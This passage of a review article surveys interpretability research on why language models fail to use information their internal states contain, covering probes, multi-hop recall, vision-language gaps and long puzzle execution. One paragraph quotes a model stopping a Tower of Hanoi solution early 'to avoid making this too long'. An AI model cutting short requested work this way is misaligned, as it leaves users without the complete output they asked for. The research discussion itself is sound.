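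Probes distinguished human from AI texts well in every model, with a typical AUC of 0.83 for chat messages and higher values for longer texts. Laubrock therefore argues that the models represent authorship but misread their own representation. However, a classifier that used only the words of the text, without a language model, did at least as well as the probes. Any system that keeps a record of the words also keeps the clues they contain, so the probes don't show that the models had worked out whether a human or an AI wrote each text.

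The clues to AI authorship also change with the type of text. A probe trained on newspaper passages ranked the chat messages backwards. A model with one fixed idea of how AI writes could be right about one kind of text and wrong about another. Most post-trained models treated long words and many nouns as signs of AI, but the AI's chat messages in this collection were less formal than the students'. This looks more like an outdated stereotype than a broken connection. Adding sixteen labeled examples to the prompt improved the judgments of chat messages in 8 of 11 cases, as expected if the stereotype caused some of the errors.

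Laubrock then tested directly whether training sets the direction of a judgment. For this test, Laubrock trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and trained some of them on 1,994 correctly labeled judgments of news articles as well.

| Texts | AUC after ordinary conversations only | AUC after adding news judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper passages | 0.48 | 0.94 |
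| Textbook summaries | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Chat messages | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Probes on the text itself gave almost the same results before and after this training, so the model had mainly learned a new way to use information that was already readable. It also wrongly applied what it had learned to individual chat messages, where its answers correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a news probe fitted before the training. For copies trained with random labels, the correlation was only 0.04. This is good evidence that information which had been readable but unused came to influence the answers.

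The results for negated statements are more complicated. Probes separated true from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus did not. Laubrock copied internal states from each model's fine-tuned version into its base version. Halfway through the layers, copying the states at the words after the statement was enough to repair the answers completely. In OLMo 2, however, copying only the states of the statement itself at layer 12 of 32 transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could evidently use the information once it was in the fine-tuned version's form. So fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated sentence, as well as how it answered questions about one.

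### Facts the model gets wrong

In the studies so far, everything the model needed was in the prompt. To answer a factual question, a model has to retrieve the answer from its weights, and it may never have learned it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside models that had wrongly answered questions such as where someone was born. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, then five more with up to 14 billion.

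A right answer counted as "readable" if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than every one of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces. A blind guess among nine candidates would succeed about 11% of the time. In the eight main models, a control probe trained on randomly chosen answers ranked the right answer first in 10.0–14.9% of the failures, and a probe trained on correct answers did so in 27.2–30.8%. The logit lens did so in 23.2–41.8%, and an improved version of it did so in 33.3–42.5%.

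Models therefore sometimes contain traces of the right answer when they answer wrongly. But each method found nothing in more than half of the failures, and all three agreed on only 9.8–16.0%. A claim that a model "knew" a particular fact may depend on the method used.

Ruscio and Thompson also raised the model's support for the right token at the final step to the level typical of its correct answers. The right token then came first in 83.0–92.2% of the failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5–38.0% of cases, because many different names can begin with the same token. The researchers had to know the right answer to make this change, so the result does not show that the model knew it. The change repaired readable failures less often, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, than unreadable failures that had started about equally far from the right answer, which suggests that a readable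 answer is not one the model almost gave.

Rewording the prompt gives better evidence. Ruscio and Thompson searched for questions that a model answered correctly under one prompt layout and wrongly under another, and found 18 to 45 per model. Changing the layout adds no facts, such as a person's birthplace, which suggests that the model already had the answer. But a model that guesses differently under each layout will sometimes be right by luck, and searching for this pattern would pick out those cases too. Ruscio and Thompson also copied the internal state entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failed one. The right token then ranked first in 55.6–88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the state came from a different question. However, the copied state may already have contained the answer by that depth, so this result doesn't establish that the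 answer was present in the failed run.

Such measurements can easily go wrong. An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's paper had a programming error that applied one step of the final calculation twice. As a result, the calculation matched one model's actual first choice only 16% of the time. They corrected the error and withdrew their conclusion that different models fail for different reasons.

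### Counting in video

In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked models that process video to count repeated actions in exercise videos and simple animations, each with 1 to 20 complete repetitions. They then used 1,000 labeled clips to train a probe on each model's final internal state, from which the model produces its answer. The table shows the average error of each model and its probe.

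| Clips | Model | Error of the answer | Error of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise videos | Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Exercise videos | Qwen3-VL 8B | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Animations | Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Animations | Qwen3-VL 8B | 7.77 | 0.59 |

Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that the models represent the count but fail to output it. Comparing the probe with the models' answers is fair in one important respect, because the step that produces the answer is about as simple as the probe and works on the same numbers, so in principle it could use whatever the probe finds. But only the probe had been trained on examples of the task. The models' answers clustered around a few numbers, such as 10 and 12.

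The animations give the most striking results and rule out some shortcuts. They all last four seconds and have no realistic scene, so neither the duration nor the type of exercise can reveal the count. But at the study's settings, a model receives only about 16 frames of each clip. Showing a disc appear and disappear takes at least two frames, so the model can see at most eight flashes. Yet the probe was within one of the right number more than 90% of the time even for clips with 14 to 20 repetitions. It can hardly have counted flashes that fell between the frames, so it had probably learned which pattern of flicker goes with which number. There is no reason to expect a model without that training to translate the pattern into a count.

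This objection is weaker for the exercise videos, which are longer and slower. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, but the probe did better than a prediction from duration alone. But for Cosmos-Reason2, a probe on the first layer's output had an error of 2.91, not much worse than the 2.49 at the end. Most of the information the probe used was therefore available almost as soon as the video entered the language model, so the probe may have relied on general properties of the images more than on any counting. Khoshnoodi and Bargal did not test whether the models' answers depended on this information, which they could have done by altering the models' internal states.

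### From "readable" to "known" to "understood"

Information that a probe can find may have no effect on what a model does. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on balanced brackets, a task for which researchers know exactly which quantities matter. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested and how far it was from its matching bracket. When the researchers removed the directions the probes had used, the models' behavior hardly changed.

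A probe can also detect something other than what its name suggests. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined models that mention several candidate answers while writing out their reasoning. A probe that seemed to detect the final answer was much better at predicting the candidate the model was about to write next. With a different model and task, the probe was better at predicting the final answer. So the same kind of result may mean that a model has settled on an answer, or only that it is about to mention one.

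The repair test is better evidence that a model knows something, and the yes-or-no logic study passes it most clearly. The same four examples preceded nearly every problem, so they could not reveal which conclusions were valid, yet the model's score rose from 50% to 81.4%. Some of the rewordings in the study of factual errors may also pass. The apples example does not, because the probe may have found only the length of the list, and removing the supposed obstacle did not help the smaller model. The video study did not include a repair.

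Knowing in this limited sense is less than understanding. *Causal Tongue-Tie* says that the gap it measures between internal states and answers is not evidence of human-style understanding, and Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating answers that can be read from a model's internal states as beliefs. If understanding means grasping connections, we should ask whether the model treats related cases alike.

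Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", then applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with AUCs of 0.18 and 0.16. It seemed to detect whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". A separate probe could still tell true negated statements from false ones perfectly, so the models had the information but had not connected it with truth in general.

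After fine-tuning, the probe for plain statements ranked the negated ones correctly more often than not, with an AUC of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus. Beckmann and Queloz look for this kind of unity in a model's concepts, where one probe works for both kinds of statement. Such unity is a better sign of understanding than a high score from a probe trained specially for each case. The result also suggests that before fine-tuning, the base models had the information but did not fully understand "not".

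### Small models and large ones

These five studies examined the internal states only of models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. Researchers choose these models because their weights are public and they take little compute to run. Many of their failures disappear in larger models. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B miscounted the ten apples, but the versions with 3 and 7 billion weights did not.

In the logic study, too, larger models had less hidden information. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.010 with 4 billion weights and 0.008 with 8 billion, and the threshold was no longer a serious problem. But a new problem appeared in the 8-billion-weight model, which wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. This lowered its accuracy to 84.8%, while taking the answers from its margin gave 94.2%. A larger model can therefore have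 almost all the right information in its scores and still leave some of it out of its written replies.

Laubrock's pilot study, which included much larger commercial models, suggests that they can have poor thresholds too. The models judged whether chat messages came from a human or an AI and rated their confidence. When the messages were ranked by these ratings, GPT-5.4-mini did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.20–0.34 depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.53–0.73 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69–0.90. None of the models labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, even though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written them. Claude's ratings often put the messages in roughly the right order, but it nearly always answered "human". This looks like the wrong threshold in the logic study, although nobody could check Claude's internal states.

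The probes also mostly examined models just before they answered, without any written reasoning. The best current systems usually reason in writing first, which gives information more chances to affect the answer. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that even a large model can use information for one task without making it available for another, but the model was doing both tasks correctly. We don't yet have comparable evidence about how often the largest models contain the right answer when they give a wrong one.

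## Why models that hold two pieces fail to join them

A model may state two facts correctly and still fail a question that combines them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced such failures through the layers of six open models. To complete one of their prompts, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

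### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

Biran and colleagues generated 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may associate her with the song, so a correct answer to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" isn't evidence of two-step reasoning. They then looked for failures in which the model had both facts, meaning that it correctly completed "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but got the full question wrong. This gave them 202 to 595 failures per model to compare with successes.

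To find out when a model represents Lennon internally, they used a method called Patchscopes. They saved the state at the word "Imagine" after each layer and inserted it into another prompt, a list of names with short descriptions that ends in a placeholder. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the state represented him.

The linking name was detected in 46–75% of successes and 41–78% of failures, so the first step seems to work about as often when the model fails as when it succeeds. The name usually appeared early, on average within the first 40% of the layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the question.

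Biran and colleagues suggest that many failures occur because the model finds the first piece too late to look up the second. Lennon's name has to move from "Imagine" to the end of the question, where later layers look up his wife. If those layers don't store who she is, the lookup fails. In the invented case, "Budapest" likewise arrived after the layer that stored the name of its river.

The evidence that the name appears late in failures is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in successes and layer 11.9 in failures. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

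More layers don't necessarily help. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the name first appeared about a third of the way through, compared with a little over a quarter in the 8B version. Mor Geva, one of the researchers, says in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* (Communications of the ACM) that bigger models still tend to use the first half of their layers for a single fact because "there is nothing that pushes the model to do it with fewer layers."

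### A second chance for the early layers

If timing is the problem, a model should do better when its early layers can use the linking name. Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*. They saved a state from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same word in an earlier layer. This added no outside facts, because the state came from the model's own processing of the question. Depending on the model and the word, back-patching produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions the model had previously got wrong.

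That figure is easy to overrate because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for 63% of the questions. Real pairs are not independent, and luck will rarely produce "Yoko Ono", but it could well produce a common answer such as the name of a large country. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical method because nobody knows in advance which layers to use.

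The obvious control is to insert states from unrelated questions and search just as many pairs of layers, but the main results don't include it. The successful pairs do form a pattern. At the last word, the best results came from moving states from upper layers to lower ones. But moving a state that far also disturbs the model more than moving it a short distance, so the pattern doesn't rule out luck.

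A state from the end of the question may also already contain the answer. Patchscopes detected the right answer there in 33–65% of the failures. In those cases, back-patching may have strengthened an answer the model had already found, instead of giving it time to look up the second fact.

### Two ways to lose the middle step

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same questions to separate two kinds of failure. A model may know that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that Moscow is Russia's capital, but fail to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country. In some cases, the model does answer "Moscow" when the question identifies Russia through something other than Dostoyevsky. In others, it fails on every such question tested. The table shows how often the researchers detected each piece of information in Llama 3 8B.

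| Information | Successes | Fails by some routes | Fails by every route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking name, at the end of the phrase that implies it | 63.1% | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| Linking name, at the end of the question | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| What the question asks for ("capital"), at the end of the question | 66.9% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Right answer, at the end of the question | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

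When the model failed by every route, "Russia" rarely reached the end of the question. Yao and colleagues call this a propagation failure, and it is a clear case of disconnection. When the model failed by only some routes, "Russia" usually did reach the end, but the model still didn't get the answer. They suggest that the signal was too weak to start the second lookup.

They then tried two repairs. Copying the state from the end of the first phrase to the end of the question usually worked better for the failures by every route, while back-patching worked better for the others. This difference is more convincing than a high success rate for either repair alone, because luck should help both kinds of failure about equally.

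The "weak signal" is still a conjecture, because the detection rates measure how often the name was readable, not how strong its signal was. What the question asked for can also go missing. The researchers could detect it in only 28.1% of the failures by every route, so delivering "Russia" would not always be enough.

### Answers that appear before the middle step

Both studies assume that the model works through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question this in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps, using cases where the model got the full question and every separate fact right. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first linking name at layer 5.6, whereas a model working strictly in order would have to produce the linking name first.

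Liu and colleagues propose that MLPs in early layers recall many associated facts at once, at several positions in the question, and attention in later layers then extracts the one that fits. If so, a model that knows each fact separately can still fail because it recalls too little when the facts are combined, or because it doesn't extract the right one. On this account, back-patching works by strengthening the early recall of the answer, and the model may never perform a separate second lookup.

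The evidence against step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the main result suggests. In GPT-J, the first linking name came before the final answer on average, regardless of the number of steps. Liu and colleagues say that this order isn't reversed in two-step questions, but when they counted individual cases in Llama 3, they found it reversed in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions. Either many two-step answers don't depend on the middle step, or the method often gets the order wrong.

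Patchscopes is unreliable in early layers, where it often produces common names that may match the answer by accident. After Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least related to the questions, the inversion in four-step questions remained, but under one version of the filter it narrowed to 5.8 against 5.9. They also don't describe removing shortcuts, which Biran and colleagues did. A model that guesses a popular capital as soon as it reads "capital" will sometimes be right, and its answer will then seem to come before the reasoning.

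### Swapping a spider for an ant

Changing the middle step is a better test of whether a model uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such a test on Claude models, using the word directions of the J-lens. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6.

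Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps put the expected new answer first in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, rather than getting it from some trace of "6" already in the "ant" direction.

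The researchers also built a representation of each middle step without the lens, by averaging the model's states over various prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part that word directions could express and a remainder. In 90 questions, swapping the first part, which held only 10–15% of the variation, changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the swap from altering the word directions.

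Opus 4.5 also seemed to work in order when it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21 first, then 42, then 49. An orderly chain may be more likely in arithmetic than in trivia, because few texts link those particular numbers, while many link "Imagine" with Yoko Ono.

So large models use unspoken middle steps, at least much of the time. Where the swaps failed, the model may have taken a shortcut, or it may have used a middle step that the lens doesn't capture. But these experiments are about how models succeed, so they can't show why a large model fails.

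### When one piece is a picture

Models that handle images have to combine information from the image with facts they have stored. A typical model has a *vision encoder*, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and an adapter, which converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that recalling a fact about something in a picture takes two steps, because the model has to identify the thing before it can retrieve the fact.

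*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared whole models with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and another has four labeled points, and the model must say which of the four corresponds to the marked one. To test the encoder alone, the researchers checked which of the four patches had numbers most similar to the marked point's. The table gives the accuracy of the encoder DINOv2, of a model built on it, and of the same model given a blank image.

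| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same use | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Picking out the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

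Visual information evidently reaches the language model, but the model makes little use of it. On four of the six tasks, the model did no better, or hardly better, with the image than without it. The same simple comparisons still worked on the states inside the language model, in most cases up to the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects improves over the first two-thirds of the language model, then drops steeply.

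The comparison with the encoder isn't entirely fair, because the researchers specified which patches to compare and how. The whole model had to find the labeled points, work out what sort of match the question called for, and choose a letter. Some of the gap may come from these extra demands. *DepthLM* supports this explanation for judgments of distance. It reports that a model with ordinary training on text answers and no change of design more than doubled the accuracy of leading vision-language models. One of the main obstacles was showing the model which pixel the question was about.

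In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same five tasks in pictures and in words. For example, a model had to count the bananas in a photograph or in a list. The circuits for the two versions shared only 18% of their components on average. Even so, the researchers could swap the parts that processed the question, or the parts that produced the answer, between the two circuits with little loss in performance. When they swapped the parts that processed the picture or the list, performance fell to the level of a random swap.

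They also found that the states for a picture gradually became more like those for the equivalent text, but only in later layers, after the model had passed the information on to the question. This looks like the timing problem again, so they tried back-patching, which moves the picture's later states into earlier layers. It raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text.

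This gain is much smaller than the one Biran and colleagues reported, but it is better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the best layers after seeing the results, but they did so for each task as a whole, not for each question. As a control, they also back-patched the text versions, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. Extra processing therefore explains some of the benefit but probably not all of it. The gains also varied by task. One model improved by 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene, while no model gained more than 2.4 points at recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark. This counts against the view that timing is the main obstacle to such recall.

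In *Encoded but Unused* (October 2026), Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues estimated how many visual mistakes involve information that the model already has. They asked two 7-billion-weight models, LLaVA and Qwen, about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. They then used a probe to check whether the model's states for the object's part of the image favored the right answer, such as "red", over its rivals. These states come before the question, so they can't depend on what it asks. The probe found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

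Because a probe can be wrong, they also calculated a minimum. They made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and counted how often the probe then found nothing:

minimum share of errors with unused evidence = 1 − (share where the probe finds nothing in the original ÷ share where it finds nothing in the degraded image)

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the original images. If it found nothing in 69.3% of the degraded ones, the minimum would be 1 − 0.156 ÷ 0.693, or 77.5%, which matches the reported figure. For Qwen, the minimum was 61.0%. The calculation assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as it does in degraded images. That could be false if the probe relies on associations. For example, it might favor "yellow" because a banana is clearly visible, without detecting the banana's color, and blurring the banana would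 remove that clue too.

Veikherman and colleagues also increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't, as we would expect if the evidence was there but unused. Clearer or larger objects might also explain this result, since they are easier for the probe to detect and for the model to recognize.

The language part of a model sometimes makes good use of the visual information it receives. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual information in three models by disabling some of the attention between parts of the image. The language part could largely make up for the loss. The connection between sight and language therefore works for some purposes and fails for others, as does the connection between two facts.

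### A broken connection or a narrow fact?

These failures may occur because the model has learned each fact properly but fails to connect them, or because it has learned the facts in too narrow a form. Perhaps it can produce "Yoko Ono" in response to the words "John Lennon" but can't use that fact when Lennon is only implied. We would hesitate to say that a person with this limitation fully understood who Lennon's wife was.

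When researchers insert new facts into a model, it can recall each fact but often fail to combine them. Yao and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with ROME, a method that changes weights in the early layers. The edited model got 86.8% of the separate facts right but only 17.6% of the questions that combined them. When they instead trained the model on tasks that required using the new facts, such as saying on which page of an imaginary book a person's country appeared, it got 90.6% of the separate facts and 57.3% of the combined questions right. A correct answer to a direct question therefore revealed little about what the model could do with the fact. But a model may be able to use inserted facts in fewer ways than facts it learns in its original training.

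The *reversal curse* is a purer case of a narrow fact, one that a model can recall in one direction but often not in the other. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. That gap alone is weak evidence, because far more people write about celebrities than about their parents. So the researchers also trained models on invented facts stated in one direction, such as that a named person had directed a particular film. When asked who directed the film, the models almost never gave the right name, and they assigned it no higher probability than a random name.

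If the models had stored the fact intact and only the connection was weak, we might expect the right name to be at least slightly more likely than a wrong one. But the models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. They evidently understood the relation between a director and a film, but had learned this fact in only one direction.

The reversal curse depends on how developers train models. In 2024 Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced it by also training on text with the word order reversed. In 2025 Yao and colleagues still listed it as a problem that needs more study. A newer model's success with celebrities' parents would not show that the curse has gone, because its training texts may state those facts in both directions. A fair test has to teach the model new facts in one direction only.

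Two-step failures look different, because the model only has to use each fact in the direction it learned. If it can name the capital of Russia by one route but not by another, that fact can combine with at least some others, so the connection is more likely at fault. If it fails by every route, the fact may be too narrow to combine with any others, but copying the linking name to the end of the question helps, which suggests that the connection is at least partly at fault.

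## Whether adding or reconnecting a part removes the failure

Copying a state from one layer to another repairs a model from the inside. Researchers can also change the whole system and see which failures go away. For example, they can give the model room to write out its work, a program to run, a checker or more training. Such a repair may carry something the model already had to the step that needed it, add a missing ability, or supply part of the answer.

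The best-known argument of this kind began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). This paper by Apple researchers reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size, and newspapers covered it widely.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
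|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
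| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | grows in proportion to the number of blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The versions without written reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, those with it did better on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones. The reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Written reasoning therefore let the models solve larger puzzles but did not remove the failure.

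The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles passed a certain size, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same point. If the models had failed only because they didn't know the method, supplying it should have helped.

### Too long, or impossible?

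*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the test for the failures. One of its objections was plainly right, because the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved with the three-seat boat used in the test. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from their revised paper, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

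Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 disks, which takes 4,095 moves. But most models failed before nine disks. In the corrected version, Lawsen therefore says that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but with eight disks the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255, and saving space doesn't explain a wrong move that early.

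Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. The program makes the 32,767 moves, so the model only has to supply the method. Textbooks contain many such programs, and a model may simply remember one. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. That comparison is fair if the question is whether the model can carry out the steps, but less fair if the question is whether it knows what they are.

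Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each reply short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. This is evidence that output length doesn't fully explain the failures, although the model now also had to resume partway through a solution each time. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onward and often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly.

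In River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat but had trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, it can repeat a simple procedure in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. This takes 197 trips for 100 pairs. With three seats, the model has to search for an arrangement that works. A puzzle with a longer solution can therefore be easier. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise argues that solution length is only one of three properties that limit how well a model can learn a puzzle, along with the number of possible moves and how local their effects are.

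### Knowing the rules and carrying them out

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied execution alone by giving models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each prompt listed common words with a number for each. In every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

Almost all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, with 32 billion weights, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Part of this is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of *s* is:

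steps = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A small improvement that hardly shows on a short test can therefore make a long task possible.

The models did worse than this formula suggests because their accuracy per step also fell as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. With an error-free record, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers put in, the more new errors the models made. This is a good test because the model still has to work out the next total, even with a clean record. The model could already look up a number and add it, but its own earlier mistakes interfered.

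Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100. GPT-5 completed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

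Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the sudden collapse on long tasks. They suggest that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up until one of them tips the model into a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions *q* in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to:

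accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (*r* × length²))

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for a task of length 50, 63% for length 100 and 22% for length 200. The model uses the same method at all three lengths, but a graph of its scores would look like a collapse.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and three reasoning models. One task was the Tower of Hanoi with the method supplied and the disks relabeled at random, so that a memorized solution would not work. But many processes could produce a similar curve, and Raju and Netrapalli did not check the models' attention directly. One of their repairs is better evidence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply by first writing each number as a polynomial, so that 7869 became 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9. The powers of *x* label the digits, which gives no information about the product but makes the right digits easier to find. Flash then did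 better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. But the polynomial prompt also supplied a method, so clearer labels may not account for all of the improvement.

The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on ordinary addition at all, because they followed no regular pattern. When the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure, its errors fitted the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, noise was not its only problem, since a person who understands addition knows that the same method works for numbers of any length.

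Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* that models understand the rules but fail to execute them. They gave 12 models problems about simple abstract machines, such as one that reads a string of letters and changes its state according to a table. The best model, OpenAI's o3, gave fully correct answers to 33% of the problems in the simplest class and 22% in the hardest.

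The paper's conclusion about understanding is based on a different measurement, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the failed answers of seven models from 1 to 5. The models scored 3.65 to 4.38 for interpreting the terminology and 2.96 to 3.98 for applying the rules. The gap between a model's two scores was only 0.16 to 0.88 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the seven models and had failed most of the problems itself. A model that cannot reliably follow the rules is a poor judge of whether another model has followed them. Using the right terminology is also weak evidence of understanding, as the potemkin results showed for definitions.

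Flawed problems may also cause some of the failures. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the model has to say how many steps the machine takes, but the machine has two different instructions for the same state and letter, so the answer depends on which one the model follows. Execution may well be the weak point, but Sinha and colleagues provide much better evidence for this than Dong and colleagues do.

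### One step at a time

If execution over many steps is the problem, it should help to have the model do only one step at a time and let an ordinary program keep track of the rest. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. In each call, they gave the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position.

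The researchers called the model repeatedly for each step until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were more often wrong. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and the calls are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is:

chance = (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Here *p* is the accuracy of a single call, *k* is the required lead and *s* is the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the model would have almost no chance of completing a million steps without voting, but about a 99.9% chance with a required lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly.

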